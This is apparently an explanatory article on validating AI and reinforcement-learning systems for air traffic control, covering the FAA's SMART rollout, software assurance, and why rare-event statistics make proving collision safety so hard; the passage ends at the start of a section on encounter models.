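# Validating AI-based systems for air traffic control: rare events, reinforcement learning and the meaning of robustness

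## Air traffic control, its layers of protection and where learning systems enter

Air traffic control (ATC) keeps aircraft a safe distance apart and traffic moving, mainly through instructions from controllers on the ground to pilots. Aviation authorities and researchers are now adding artificial intelligence (AI) to parts of this work. AI here means software whose behaviour comes largely from training on data or in simulation rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Validating such a system means showing, before anyone relies on it, that it does what controllers and passengers need in real traffic. This is hard because ATC is already so safe that the failures that matter most hardly ever appear in records or tests.

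### What controllers do

Authorities divide the sky into sectors, and one controller or a small team looks after each. Tower controllers handle the runways, approach controllers handle arrivals and departures, and en route controllers handle aircraft in the cruise. They direct aircraft mainly by issuing clearances, which authorise a pilot to proceed under stated conditions, such as a route, an altitude limit or a speed. The pilot reads the clearance back, and the controller listens for mistakes.

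Controllers must keep aircraft apart by at least a set distance, called the separation minimum. In en route airspace under radar, it is commonly 5 nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically, and the horizontal minimum often falls to 3 nautical miles nearer to airports. Only one of the two distances has to be met. Two airliners 2 nautical miles apart horizontally are properly separated at 35,000 and 36,000 feet, but at 35,000 and 35,500 feet there is a loss of separation. Most losses of separation do not result in a collision or near-collision.

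Two jets flying head-on at 480 knots each close at 960 knots, or 16 nautical miles a minute, so they cover the 5-mile separation minimum in only about 19 seconds. The minimum is meant to leave time for somebody to notice an error and correct it.

### Three layers of protection

*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes three layers of protection against collisions between aircraft, and controllers are only one of them.

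The first layer, strategic separation, covers route design and flight planning hours or days ahead. For example, eastbound aircraft must fly at odd altitudes (in thousands of feet) and westbound aircraft at even ones, which removes most head-on conflicts before takeoff. This layer also includes flow management. When planners expect more flights in a sector than its controllers can handle, they delay some at the gate or reroute them.

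Tactical separation, the controller's core task, means keeping aircraft apart by issuing clearances minutes ahead. Software has helped with this for decades. Once aircraft transponders began reporting altitude to ground radar in the 1970s, computers could project each aircraft's path and warn the controller of a coming conflict. In less structured airspace, such as the circuit around a small airfield without a tower, pilots do this themselves by looking out of the window.

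Airborne collision avoidance is the last layer and is most active in the final minute. Two mid-air collisions in the United States, over San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos in 1986, led to rules requiring large aircraft to carry equipment that works in parallel with ATC and guides the crew directly. The system now in general use is the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). It extends the paths of both aircraft in straight lines and, if they will pass too close too soon, chooses an avoidance manoeuvre in two steps. First, it compares a standard climb with a standard descent, allowing five seconds for the pilot to react, and picks the direction that gives more vertical distance at the closest point. Then it picks the gentlest manoeuvre in that direction that still gives the required distance. In simulation studies cited by Katz and colleagues, TCAS reduced collision risk by a factor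 of about 8 when only one of the two aircraft carried it.

According to Katz and colleagues, worldwide jet traffic grew eightfold between 1970 and 2025, to more than 75 million flight hours a year. Over the same period, the risk of a mid-air collision for jet transports fell by a factor of nearly one hundred, to about one per 650 million flight hours, or roughly one collision every nine years at today's traffic. The figures do not show how much each layer of protection contributed, since radar, training, procedures and TCAS all improved over those decades.

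The layers are also not fully independent, so their failure rates cannot simply be multiplied together. In July 2002, a controller told the crew of an aircraft over Überlingen, in southern Germany, to descend while TCAS was instructing them to climb. The crew followed the controller, the other aircraft descended on its own TCAS advice, and the two collided, killing 71 people. Either layer's instruction might have worked alone. Anyone who adds a new source of advice therefore has to study how it interacts with the others, as well as how often it is wrong.

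### Where AI comes in

AI can enter at several points on this scale, and the time left to catch a mistake shrinks along the way.

Flow prediction belongs to the strategic layer. A model forecasts demand for a sector this afternoon, or where thunderstorms will close routes, and planners adjust the schedule. A bad forecast usually causes delays, and people have hours to notice it. Conflict alerts belong to the tactical layer, where a learned model might predict an aircraft's climb better than a straight line does. A missed alert matters within a couple of minutes. Other systems advise on how to resolve a conflict ("turn the northern aircraft right by 20 degrees"), and the controller accepts or rejects the advice. The most autonomous systems issue the clearance themselves. Researchers study these systems in simulated airspace, and most of the hard validation questions concern them.

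The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which drafts and applies EU aviation safety rules, instead sorts AI into four levels by how work is divided between machine and human. EASA (2026) set out these levels in a paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation directors. The ATC examples below are illustrative and do not come from EASA.

| Level | EASA's description, shortened | Example in air traffic control |
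|---|---|---|
| 0: non-decisional information automation | Automated gathering and analysis of information, with no direct user interaction and no link to a decision | A model that sorts archived radar tracks for later study |
| 1: augmentation and assistance | Support for a person who gathers information, analyses it or decides | A traffic forecast, a conflict alert or a suggested turn |
| 2: cooperation or collaboration | Automatic decisions or actions under human oversight | A system that issues routine clearances while a controller watches and can step in |
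| 3: advanced automation | Automated operation with little or no human intervention in real time | A system that runs a sector by itself |

The levels do not rank systems by danger. A delay forecast and a suggested turn are both at level 1, but a wrong turn can bring two aircraft together within minutes. EASA therefore wants the assurance effort (the evidence and argument that a system is acceptably safe for its use) to scale with both the safety risk and how much people rely on the output. Under EASA's test, a tool used by an approved organisation needs formal qualification if people rely on its output in a safety-related activity without full, independent verification, but may not need it if somebody does verify the output this way. EASA also warns that placing a person "in the loop" is not enough, because operators may trust a system too much or too little.

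### SMART, an AI tool in service

The most prominent AI system in use in US air traffic management belongs near the safe end of the scale. On 21 September 2026 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation and runs its air traffic control, began limited use of Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART). It started with flights at the three main Washington-area airports (Wilkinson, 2026, *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace*). Air Space Intelligence developed SMART under a 12-year contract worth about $875 million. According to the Department of Transportation's *MODERN SKIES* (2026), the contract also covers a new technical backbone for the FAA's national command centre, and SMART is an enhancement within that backbone.

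SMART combines about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and controller staffing. It uses them to predict where demand could exceed capacity and to recommend routes and departure times. According to Pope (2026), in *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool to all 22 US en route*, FAA specialists at a SMART centre in Washington review the data and send scheduling recommendations to the command centre in Warrenton, Virginia. The command centre passes them to the facilities that handle the affected airspace, and managers there decide whether to act.

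So SMART does not issue clearances or decide the distance between two particular aircraft. The FAA's one-page description, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, places the tool in a planning layer beside the existing systems and leaves controllers responsible for separation. SMART would be level 1 on EASA's scale, which does not bind the FAA.

The official account of SMART's purpose is somewhat inconsistent. Wilkinson reported at the launch that the tool was meant to cut delays and cancellations, not to improve safety. The FAA's one-page description leaves separation to the controllers but adds that SMART helps them with it. If the FAA means this, the tool has a safety function, however indirect, and needs safety evidence as well as delay statistics.

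The critics started from the missing evidence. On 9 October more than two dozen lawmakers asked the FAA to pause the tool, in a letter that the Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (2026) published. They had seen no safety evaluation or test report, and they had heard that front-line staff learned of the launch days before it or not at all. They cited research on automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on automated recommendations, which they feared would be worse among overworked staff. Several of their questions are ones that any assessor would ask:

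- Which AI models does SMART use, and how does it perform in severe weather, with degraded data or during an outage?
- Did the FAA complete and sign a safety risk management document, and did it waive any review step to meet the launch date?
- Can controllers and traffic specialists override a recommendation after local managers have accepted it, and who records that?
- Does SMART count as "high-impact" AI under federal policy, which would require testing before deployment and an independently reviewed impact assessment?

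Four days later, most of the Democrats on the House transportation committee asked the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, to investigate. Wilkinson (2026), in *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace*, quotes their worry that SMART might "hallucinate safety-critical information". The worry may be misplaced, because hallucination is mainly a fault of generative models such as chatbots, and the launch announcement described SMART as predictive AI. But an outsider cannot tell without an answer to the question about models.

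The FAA has responded mostly by stressing that people make the final decisions. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy and FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford both made this point, and Duffy said at the launch, "This tool won't manage airspace." Representative Don Beyer of Virginia, an early sceptic, told Graham (2026), in *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*, that a conversation with Bedford had eased some worries. Beyer nevertheless co-led the letter asking for a pause a week later, and called for independently verified testing.

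On 10 November the FAA extended SMART to the airspace of all 22 US en route centres. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*, noted that the announcement did not address the questions about testing and training. The lawmakers had understood that a 90-day evaluation would come before any national deployment, but the FAA expanded SMART on day 50.

The FAA reported that 180 flights had been rerouted since September, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel each. That is between three and four flights a day, and about 30 hours saved in total. These figures measure efficiency, and 180 reroutes would provide almost no evidence about safety even if the FAA had collected the data for that purpose.

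Three days after the expansion, a telecommunications failure led to a nationwide ground stop. The FAA ruled out SMART as a contributor, saying the tool does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system. Twenty-four House Democrats wrote again on 24 November and asked for a reply by the end of the month. According to Ryan (2026), in *Lawmakers Question FAA’s Nationwide AI Rollout*, they had still received no substantive evidence that the FAA had validated the system before expanding it.

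The FAA seems right that SMART cannot directly put two aircraft on a collision course, but its answer is weaker on indirect risks. A reroute that saves one flight ten minutes also adds that flight to another controller's sector, and a forecast that underestimates demand leaves a controller with more traffic than planned. Errors in the strategic layer therefore add workload in the tactical layer. Whether that effect is large enough to matter is an empirical question. EASA's test suggests examining whether the specialists and local managers check each recommendation against other information or mostly pass it on.

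### How engineers assure conventional ground software

The safety risk management document that the lawmakers asked about is part of an established routine. The FAA's *ATO SMS Manual* (2026) sets out the safety management system for the agency's operating arm, the Air Traffic Organization, and European service providers have comparable duties. The details differ, but the safety reasoning for conventional software is much the same everywhere.

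Engineers first identify hazards, such as a conflict alert failing to warn that two aircraft are about to lose separation. They judge how severe the consequences could be and how likely they are, given the other protections, and use this to set safety requirements and a level of rigour for the software. The usual standard for ground systems, published as DO-278A by the American body RTCA and as ED-109A by the European body EUROCAE, has six assurance levels. The lowest has almost no requirements, while the highest requires developers to show, among other things, that their tests exercised every condition in every decision in the code and that each condition can by itself change that decision's outcome.

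Then comes the tracing. Developers break each requirement into more detailed ones until a programmer can implement them, and they keep a record that links every requirement to code and tests, and every piece of code back to a requirement. Suppose the requirement is to warn the controller whenever two aircraft at the same altitude will come within 5 nautical miles of each other in the next two minutes. With r as the position of one aircraft relative to the other and v as its relative velocity, the straight-line prediction is:

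time to closest approach: t* = −(r · v) / (v · v)

distance at that time: d = |r + v t*|

Suppose the other aircraft is 20 miles ahead and 3 miles to one side, and the pair closes at 16 miles a minute. Then t* is 20/16 minutes, or 75 seconds, and d is 3 miles. The pair will break the 5-mile minimum after 60 seconds, so the software must raise an alert. A tester can do this calculation by hand, compare it with the program's output, and trace any disagreement to the lines of code responsible.

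Tracing helps with verification, which checks that the system meets its specification. It helps much less with validation, which asks whether the specified system is the one that users need. An alert that assumes aircraft fly in straight lines will sometimes warn of conflicts that never happen and miss others that do, even if it is coded perfectly, because aircraft turn and level off. Validation is difficult even for TCAS, which uses no machine learning. Engineers wrote its rules by hand and anyone can read them, yet Katz and colleagues report that changing the logic or a single parameter can have far-reaching effects on collision risk and alert rate that are hard to predict. Small changes therefore need extensive analysis before approval.

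Developers of conventional software can always say which requirement a piece of code serves, even if the software is not transparent in every respect. Trained models have no such link, and EASA concedes that their behaviour may be hard to describe fully by passing requirements down in the conventional way.

### Reinforcement learning in brief

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system by trial and error, usually in a simulator. For two aircraft at the same altitude on crossing tracks, the state is the set of numbers that describes the situation, such as their positions, speeds, headings and altitudes. The actions are the instructions available every few seconds, such as "do nothing", "turn left 10 degrees" or "climb 1,000 feet". After each action, the simulator moves the aircraft forward and returns a reward, a number set by a formula the designers chose, perhaps −1 for each instruction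 and −1,000 for a loss of separation. A policy is the rule that gives an action for every state, often a neural network with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers. Training runs many such encounters and adjusts the network so that actions that led to a higher total reward become more likely. The underlying mathematical model is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, the probability T(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and the reward R(s, a). "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the aircraft got there. The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward.

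Those two reward values imply a safety judgement. If an instruction carries a penalty of 1 and a loss of separation carries a penalty of 1,000, an instruction is worth giving only when it lowers the probability of a loss of separation by more than one in a thousand. This threshold follows from the reward and was never written down as a requirement. A designer who changes the reward for an instruction from −1 to −2 to discourage needless turns also doubles the threshold.

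An MDP can be solved without trial and error. For example, the designers of ACAS X, the family of systems intended to succeed TCAS, computed its advice from an explicit model of how encounters develop.

### What makes approval hard

A developer seeking approval for a learned system that helps keep aircraft apart faces three difficulties that make each other worse. One is that the events that matter are rare. Collisions occur about once in 650 million flight hours, so neither recorded traffic nor any affordable trial will contain enough bad outcomes to count. The evidence therefore has to come from simulation, and somebody then has to justify the simulator.

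The learned policy is another difficulty for validation. When assessors of conventional software cannot test everything, they can trace a behaviour to the code that produces it. A neural network has no line of code for "turn the northern aircraft". Its weights jointly produce that output in some states and a different one in others. The network may behave well in a million simulated encounters and badly in the next, and assessors will have no document that shows where the two cases differ.

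The last difficulty is that everyone involved wants the system to be robust but may mean different things by the word. EASA tells authorities to ask applicants about the robustness of their models. A machine learning researcher may take this to mean that a small error in a radar position does not change the output. An ATC engineer is more likely to think of a radar that fails altogether, or a line of storms that sends thirty aircraft through a gap where there are usually five. A policy can pass the researcher's test and fail the engineer's, so a reader who sees it called "robust" in a report won't know which test it passed.

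## Why test hours cannot demonstrate the required safety

The estimate by Katz and colleagues of one jet collision per 650 million flight hours is imprecise. At 75 million flight hours a year, it rests on about one collision in nine years, and a count of one is statistically compatible with a true average of anywhere from 0.03 to 5.6 collisions over that period. A single accident, such as the January 2025 collision near Washington in which 67 people died according to BriefGlance's *Crowded Skies* (2026), can therefore change the estimate a lot. A new system has no such record, so assessors compare whatever evidence they have with a target.

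### Target levels of safety

A target level of safety is the accident rate that authorities will accept from a stated cause. The figures most used for separation appear in the *Manual on a 300 m (1 000 ft) Vertical Separation Minimum* (2012), published by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation. The manual concerns the cut in vertical separation from 2,000 to 1,000 feet at cruising altitudes. Several states worked out an acceptable rate, mostly by projecting historical accident data to about the year 2000, allowing for some improvement, and assigning vertical collisions a share of the total. Their answers ranged from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ fatal accidents per flight hour, and an ICAO panel settled on 2.5 × 10⁻⁹.

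That figure covered only errors in holding altitude. It left out turbulence, emergency descents, and mistakes by pilots and controllers. When the North Atlantic became the first region to adopt the smaller minimum, in 1997, its planners added a second target of 5 × 10⁻⁹ for loss of vertical separation from any cause. ICAO guidance recommends the same value for each dimension (vertical, lateral and along the track) in newer en route systems.

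ICAO counts one collision as two accidents, so a target of 5 × 10⁻⁹ accidents per flight hour allows one collision per 400 million flight hours in each dimension. The world's jets have one collision per 650 million flight hours in all dimensions together. A new system that only just met the target could make flying less safe than it is now.

According to *Quantitative Safety Levels*, European states and service providers derive their own targets from a broader ceiling of 1.55 × 10⁻⁸ accidents per flight hour. The ceiling is part of EUROCONTROL's *Risk Assessment and Mitigation in ATM* (2001), which required providers to assess the risk of every change to their equipment, procedures and human roles. It covers all accidents to which air traffic management contributes, so it can't be compared directly with a limit on collisions in one dimension.

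The usual limit for onboard equipment is 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why this is less extreme than it looks. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of one such failure, and each aircraft carries many critical systems.

### The zero-failure bound

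Suppose that failures arrive at random at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability of seeing none in n hours is

P(no failures) = e^(−λn)

An assessor who has just watched a clean test does not know λ, but can reject any value that would have made the clean result improbable. With 5% as the limit of what counts as improbable, the largest value that survives satisfies e^(−λn) = 0.05, so

λ = ln(20) / n ≈ 3 / n

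After n hours without failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n per hour. Supporting a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour therefore requires 3 billion hours without failure, which is 40 years of world jet traffic with every aircraft exposed to the new system.

| Rate per flight hour | Event | Clean hours needed | Years of world jet traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55 × 10⁻⁸ | Accident, under the European ceiling in *Quantitative Safety Levels* | 190 million | 2.6 |
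| 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ | Collision, under the all-cause vertical target of ICAO | 1.2 billion | 16 |
| 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ | Collision, at the present rate given by Katz and colleagues | 2 billion | 26 |
| 10⁻⁹ | Catastrophic equipment failure, as quoted by Littlewood and Strigini | 3 billion | 40 |

A system that meets the requirement can still fail the test. If its true rate is exactly 10⁻⁹, it has only a 5% chance of running for 3 billion hours without a failure. To have about a three-in-four chance of passing, it needs a true rate ten times lower than required. If one failure does occur, the upper limit rises to about 4.7/n, and the test must be extended to about 4.7 billion hours.

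A realistic trial is tiny by comparison. A learned system that handled a sector with an average of 15 aircraft, day and night for a year, would accumulate about 131,000 flight hours. If no collisions occurred, the upper limit on the collision rate would be 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ per flight hour, roughly 15,000 times the present rate.

The same problem appears in live operations. Aircraft flew 2.39 million hours in the high-level airspace of the North Atlantic in 2025 without an accident, according to ICAO's *NAT Annual Safety Report* (2025). ICAO still estimated the vertical collision risk there at 22 × 10⁻⁹ accidents per flight hour, more than four times the target. If a collision counts as two accidents, the chance of a year without a collision was 99.4% at the target rate and 97.4% at the estimated rate. The accident-free year was therefore almost no evidence of which rate was closer to the truth.

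### Butler and Finelli's argument

In 1993 two NASA researchers applied this reasoning to software. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, first had to deal with an objection. Software does not wear out, and a program either meets its specification or doesn't, so a failure rate might seem meaningless. Their answer is that the inputs vary unpredictably. If each input triggers a fault with probability p, and K inputs arrive per hour, the probability of a failure within t hours is

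P(t) = 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt) ≈ 1 − e^(−pKt)

The same exponential law applies here, so the test times are the same as before. For a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour flight, the mean time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours. One copy of the program would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure, and 10,000 copies running in parallel would run for an average of 114 years before one of them failed.

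Butler and Finelli then ruled out two ways around this problem. The first is to extrapolate from how a program improves as engineers find and remove its faults. They fitted a trend to data from an experiment in which a program's failure probability fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 per input over six recorded stages of bug removal. On that trend, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required level, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. The second is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and combine the outputs by voting. This greatly improves reliability if the versions fail independently, but an experiment with 27 versions and a million inputs found many more shared failures than independent versions would produce.

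They did find one exception, and it matters for air traffic control. The expected test time is

T = R × K × t / P

where R is the time needed to test one input and P is the permitted failure probability over t hours. With a tenth of a second per test and the same requirement as before, a program that takes ten inputs a second needs 1.14 million years. One that takes an input each minute needs 1,900 years, and one that takes an input each month needs 16 days. Butler and Finelli set the exception aside because real-time systems such as flight controls are fast. But a system that gives clearances for a sector might make only a few decisions a minute. At one decision a minute, 1,900 years of computing spread over 10,000 processors takes about ten weeks.

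So for a slow system, the number of tests needed is no longer a sufficient objection. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible. They argue that confidence is then limited by other doubts, such as whether the test environment is trustworthy and whether the program that marks answers right or wrong is correct. In air traffic control, the test environment includes simulated pilots, weather and radar. An error in any of these could affect every simulated hour, and running more hours would not reveal it.

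The argument also concerns what people can demonstrate, not what they can build, since some software has proved very reliable over years of use. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, disputes the broader pessimism that some readers took from this debate. Ashmore shows that quantifying reliability works in at least one meaningful case, but concedes that it is unlikely to be practical everywhere. Ashmore also warns that engineers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. Littlewood and Strigini deny having set a universal numerical limit. The reliability that can be demonstrated depends on the system, the evidence and the confidence required.

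### Prior evidence and credit for other layers

Test hours are seldom the only evidence, and Bayesian analysis offers a way to add the rest. An assessor starts with a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what was believable about the failure rate before the test, and updates it with the result. Littlewood and Strigini use a prior with two parameters, a and b. After t₀ hours without failure, the probability of surviving another t hours is

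R(t) = [(b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t)]^a

For an assessor with no prior knowledge, this reduces to t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without failure, the system has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure. For an even chance of running a billion hours without failure, it must first have run a billion without failure.

A strong prior changes the answer, but the conclusion then rests almost entirely on the prior. If a = 1, the median time to failure is b + t₀. To meet a required median of a million hours with only 1,000 hours of testing, b has to be 999,000. The assessor must therefore have believed before the test that the median was 999,000 hours, and the test adds only the remaining 1,000.

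Such a belief needs a basis, which could be the past success of the development method. If all n earlier products of the method met their targets and the assessor knew nothing else, the probability that the next one will is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 92%, which leaves an 8% chance that the new system misses its target. The formula also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, which is doubtful for a first learned controller.

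Another approach is to argue from confidence that the software has no faults. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) proposes an experimental test of a theory that uses this confidence to make a conservative prediction of failure-free operation. If an assessor is justifiably 90% sure that a program is free of faults, the probability that it will never fail is at least 90%, however long it runs. This approach suits a short program that engineers can check line by line, but it is a poor fit for a neural network, because training produces an approximation that its developers expect to be wrong now and then.

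Taking credit for other layers of protection is more useful in practice. If TCAS's roughly eightfold reduction in risk also applied to a new controller's errors, a requirement of 10⁻⁹ collisions per hour would allow 8 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous errors per hour. The failure-free test would then shrink from 3 billion hours to 375 million, which is still five years of world jet traffic.

Much larger reductions in testing are possible where conventional equipment checks the learned part. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) describes a landing system in which a neural network finds the runway in camera images while conventional subsystems monitor and bound its output. Its illustrative hazard analysis allows the runway detector to fail once in 10,000 approaches, although some failures elsewhere in the aircraft may occur only once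 in a billion. Testing the detector to this level is feasible, since about 30,000 representative approaches without an error would support the figure.

All such credit depends on the layers not failing together, which tests cannot easily establish. Butler and Finelli consider programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they fail together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing will probably show no joint failure, even though the joint rate is about a thousand times what independence would predict. The available credit also shrinks as autonomy grows, because a system that replaces the controller removes the person who would have caught many of its errors.

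### Precursors and when they mislead

Precursors are milder events that come before an accident or share its causes, such as losses of separation and large deviations from an assigned altitude. They are frequent enough to count. ICAO's *SATMA Activities 2025* gives a rate of 7.8 × 10⁻⁵ large height deviations per flight hour over the South Atlantic, or one in about 12,800 hours. The imaginary one-sector trial would produce ten events at that rate. An analyst can then estimate

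collision rate = precursor rate × probability that a precursor becomes a collision

ICAO justified 1,000-foot separation at high altitude in a similar way, without having to wait for a collision. Its specification assumes that an aircraft passes opposite-direction traffic at the adjacent level 2.5 times an hour, and that in 5.8% of those passes the two are laterally aligned closely enough to collide. It limits the probability that the pair has lost its 1,000 feet of vertical separation to 1.7 × 10⁻⁸. Multiplying the three numbers gives the technical target of 2.5 × 10⁻⁹.

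This worked because altimetry errors behave regularly. ICAO allows fewer than 2 errors in 1,000 to exceed 300 feet, 3.5 in a million to exceed 500 feet and 1.6 in 10 million to exceed 650 feet. Measurements of the common small errors are therefore evidence about the rare large ones. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software lacks this continuity. It fails on particular, non-obvious combinations of events, not because some measurable stress gets too high. A learned policy that always keeps aircraft at least 6 miles apart in testing may still steer one aircraft into another when an unusual combination of speeds and headings occurs.

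Precursors can also mislead in conventional operations. CANSO's *Air Navigation Safety Performance* (2026), a paper from the trade association of air navigation service providers, argues that losses of separation are becoming a weaker guide to risk. Some encounters are dangerous even though the aircraft keep the minimum separation, while some breaches involve little danger. Two jets at the same altitude and 5.1 miles apart are compliant even if they are closing head-on at 16 miles a minute, while two jets 4.8 miles apart on diverging tracks are in breach. CANSO proposes an additional measure, Time to Conflict, which projects both trajectories as if no pilot or controller would intervene. A large provider may find thousands of potentially risky encounters a day this way. Early work suggests that the encounters ranked highest by this measure match those picked out by fuller collision models,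 but CANSO says more research is needed.

The number of events can even rise while the estimated risk falls. Reports of deviations and related events in the North Atlantic rose by 38% in 2025, from 478 to 661, which ICAO attributes mainly to a change in how crews receive their oceanic clearance. Yet the estimated vertical collision risk fell by about a third, and the lateral risk by 40%. Two unusually long events produced 44% of the vertical estimate, so that estimate depends heavily on how they were modelled.

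A precursor must also be much more common than the accident. *Assessment of changes in collision risk of North Atlantic air traffic* found that reported sightings of aircraft straying from an adjacent track could not reveal even a severe increase in collision risk, because there were too few sightings per expected collision.

For a learned controller, the main concern is the second factor in the formula, the probability that a loss of separation becomes a collision. Analysts estimate this probability from traffic that people control. Suppose their estimate is 1 in 10,000, and a new system has 90% fewer losses of separation. If 1 in 100 of its losses becomes a collision, because its failures are rare but severe, its collision rate is still ten times higher. Training can encourage this pattern if the reward penalises every loss of separation equally, because nothing in the reward then favours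 making the remaining losses less severe. Precursors can still reveal an unsafe system, but a low count does not show that a new system is safe until somebody has examined how its precursors develop.

### Hazards missing from the records

The shortage of bad outcomes makes a machine-learning system harder to build as well as to test, because recorded traffic shows what happened after controllers had acted to prevent hazards. The North Atlantic report gives a rare measurement of this. In 2025 the leading contributing factor was a mismatch between the flight plan and the clearance, often because the crew had not acted on a changed route. It contributed to 39% of reported events, and in 90% of these a controller stepped in before the aircraft deviated. The written reports record these near-mistakes, but the flight tracks would show aircraft going where they should.

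Suppose developers train a conflict alert on such tracks, using 1,000 cases in which two aircraft were heading for a loss of separation. Controllers resolved 990 of them, so the tracks contain 10 losses of separation and 990 safe outcomes that began in much the same way. A model trained to predict the outcome will learn that this geometry leads to a loss of separation about 1% of the time. That prediction is accurate as long as controllers keep intervening. If they start to wait for the alert, it becomes badly wrong, and the developers could not have foreseen this from the historical data.

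Labelling each case by what would have happened without intervention, as Time to Conflict does, partly solves this problem, but the labels are only as good as the projection of what the aircraft would have done. A model that copies controllers' actions has few examples of how to recover from a bad situation, because good controllers seldom get into one, and the model's own small errors may lead to one. Reinforcement learning in a simulator does not depend on recorded tracks, but as the policy improves, it encounters fewer dangerous states during training.

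### Average accuracy and generalisation bounds

Machine learning developers usually report average performance on a test set, which consists of cases kept out of training. An average can hide failures in rare, dangerous cases. If one encounter in 100,000 has a dangerous geometry, a model that fails in all such encounters and handles the rest correctly scores 99.999%.

The targets in current aviation projects are far from the required failure rate. The *MLEAP Final Report*, by Belkacem, Ioualalen and colleagues, concluded a two-year study for EASA in May 2024 on how to approve machine learning. The project aimed for a word error rate of 10% in a tool that transcribes controllers' speech and 95% accuracy in one that detects damage to aircraft. Nobody asks these tools to meet 10⁻⁹ alone, but a test programme designed to confirm 95% accuracy can do little to show that a system meets a requirement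 stated in failures per billion hours.

Durand and colleagues recommend including more rare cases in test sets than ordinary traffic would, and weighting each case by how likely it is in operation. The weights correct the average, but the likelihoods must be known, and a tenfold error in the weight of a deadly case can change the estimated risk tenfold. Belkacem and colleagues tested methods for judging whether a dataset is complete and representative. They found the methods useful for organising an assessment, but none isolated the individual influences on completeness, and all required expert interpretation.

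Statistical learning theory offers something that looks stronger: a generalisation bound, which limits a model's error on new cases drawn from the same source as the training data. One simple version shows how these bounds work. Let H be the set of all models that the training could have produced, and let |H| be their number. A model with a true error rate above ε gets n independent cases all right with probability at most e^(−εn). The probability that any such model in H does so is at most |H| e^(−εn). Setting this equal to δ, the accepted chance of being wrong, gives

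ε = [ln|H| + ln(1/δ)] / n

A small neural network with 10,000 adjustable numbers, each stored in 32 bits, has 2^320,000 possible settings, so ln|H| is about 222,000. If the trained network makes no mistakes on a million independent encounters and δ is 5%, the bound guarantees an error rate of at most 22%. To guarantee an error rate of at most 10⁻⁹ per encounter, the developers would need about 220 trillion error-free encounters.

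More refined methods reduce the first term, sometimes greatly. A separate test set removes it, because the developers fix the model before they see the test cases and |H| becomes 1. This leaves ln(20)/n, or about 3/n, which is the zero-failure bound again. No refinement gets below this bound without further assumptions about the model or the traffic. Belkacem and colleagues also list misunderstanding these bounds as a common mistake in practice, since some of the measures used are negatively correlated with how well a model generalises.

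Both calculations require independent cases from the traffic that the system will meet. A million radar updates may come from only a few thousand encounters, and only the encounters count as independent cases. If a controller's instructions change the traffic, a guarantee based on last year's recordings does not apply to the new traffic.

### Rare hazards that people can list, and those they cannot

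Some rare events are easy to foresee. Engineers know that a transponder can report a wrong altitude, that a cabin can lose pressure and force an emergency descent, and that a radar can fail during a storm. They can estimate how often each event happens, build it into a simulator and test the system against it thousands of times, so its low probability is mainly a problem of calculation.

Other hazards are not on any list. EUROCONTROL requires providers to identify the credible hazards of a change, including those that arise from interactions between people, procedures and equipment, but no method can prove that the list is complete. The FAA manual warns that unanticipated safety events often occur during the move to a new way of operating, especially if it differs substantially from current practice. In the North Atlantic, most of the extra reports in early 2025 came from the area controlled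 from Gander, Canada, when it began using the new clearance procedure. The number of reports returned to normal in the second half of the year, after the problems were addressed. An AI controller would be a much bigger change than a new way to deliver clearances.

Statistics provide a little information about unlisted hazards. The share of past incidents whose kind has appeared only once is a standard estimate of the chance that the next incident will be of a new kind. If 12 of 1,000 reports describe something that no other report describes, the chance is about 1.2%. This estimate doesn't measure how severe the new kind will be, and it assumes that future conditions will resemble those in which the reports were collected, but a new system changes those conditions.

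Real operation has the advantage of exposing the system to unlisted hazards at their natural frequency, so the 3/n limit includes them, though the limit is weak at practical values of n. A simulator can supply billions of hours, but its limit applies only to the hazards and interactions that its designers represented, whether or not they thought of each one individually.

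## Estimating the probability of rare encounters by simulation

Most simulated flight hours would be uneventful, so analysts who study collision risk skip nearly all of them. They simulate only the minute or so around a close encounter between two aircraft and count how often it ends in a near mid-air collision (NMAC), in which the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. Counting NMACs instead of collisions lets analysts treat each aircraft as a point and ignore its shape. The collision rate is then

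collision rate = encounters per flight hour × P(NMAC | encounter) × P(collision | NMAC)

Recorded traffic gives the encounter rate, and Katz and colleagues put the chance that an NMAC is also a collision below one in ten. The probability that an encounter becomes an NMAC has to come from simulation, because it depends on the system under test.

### From radar tracks to an encounter model

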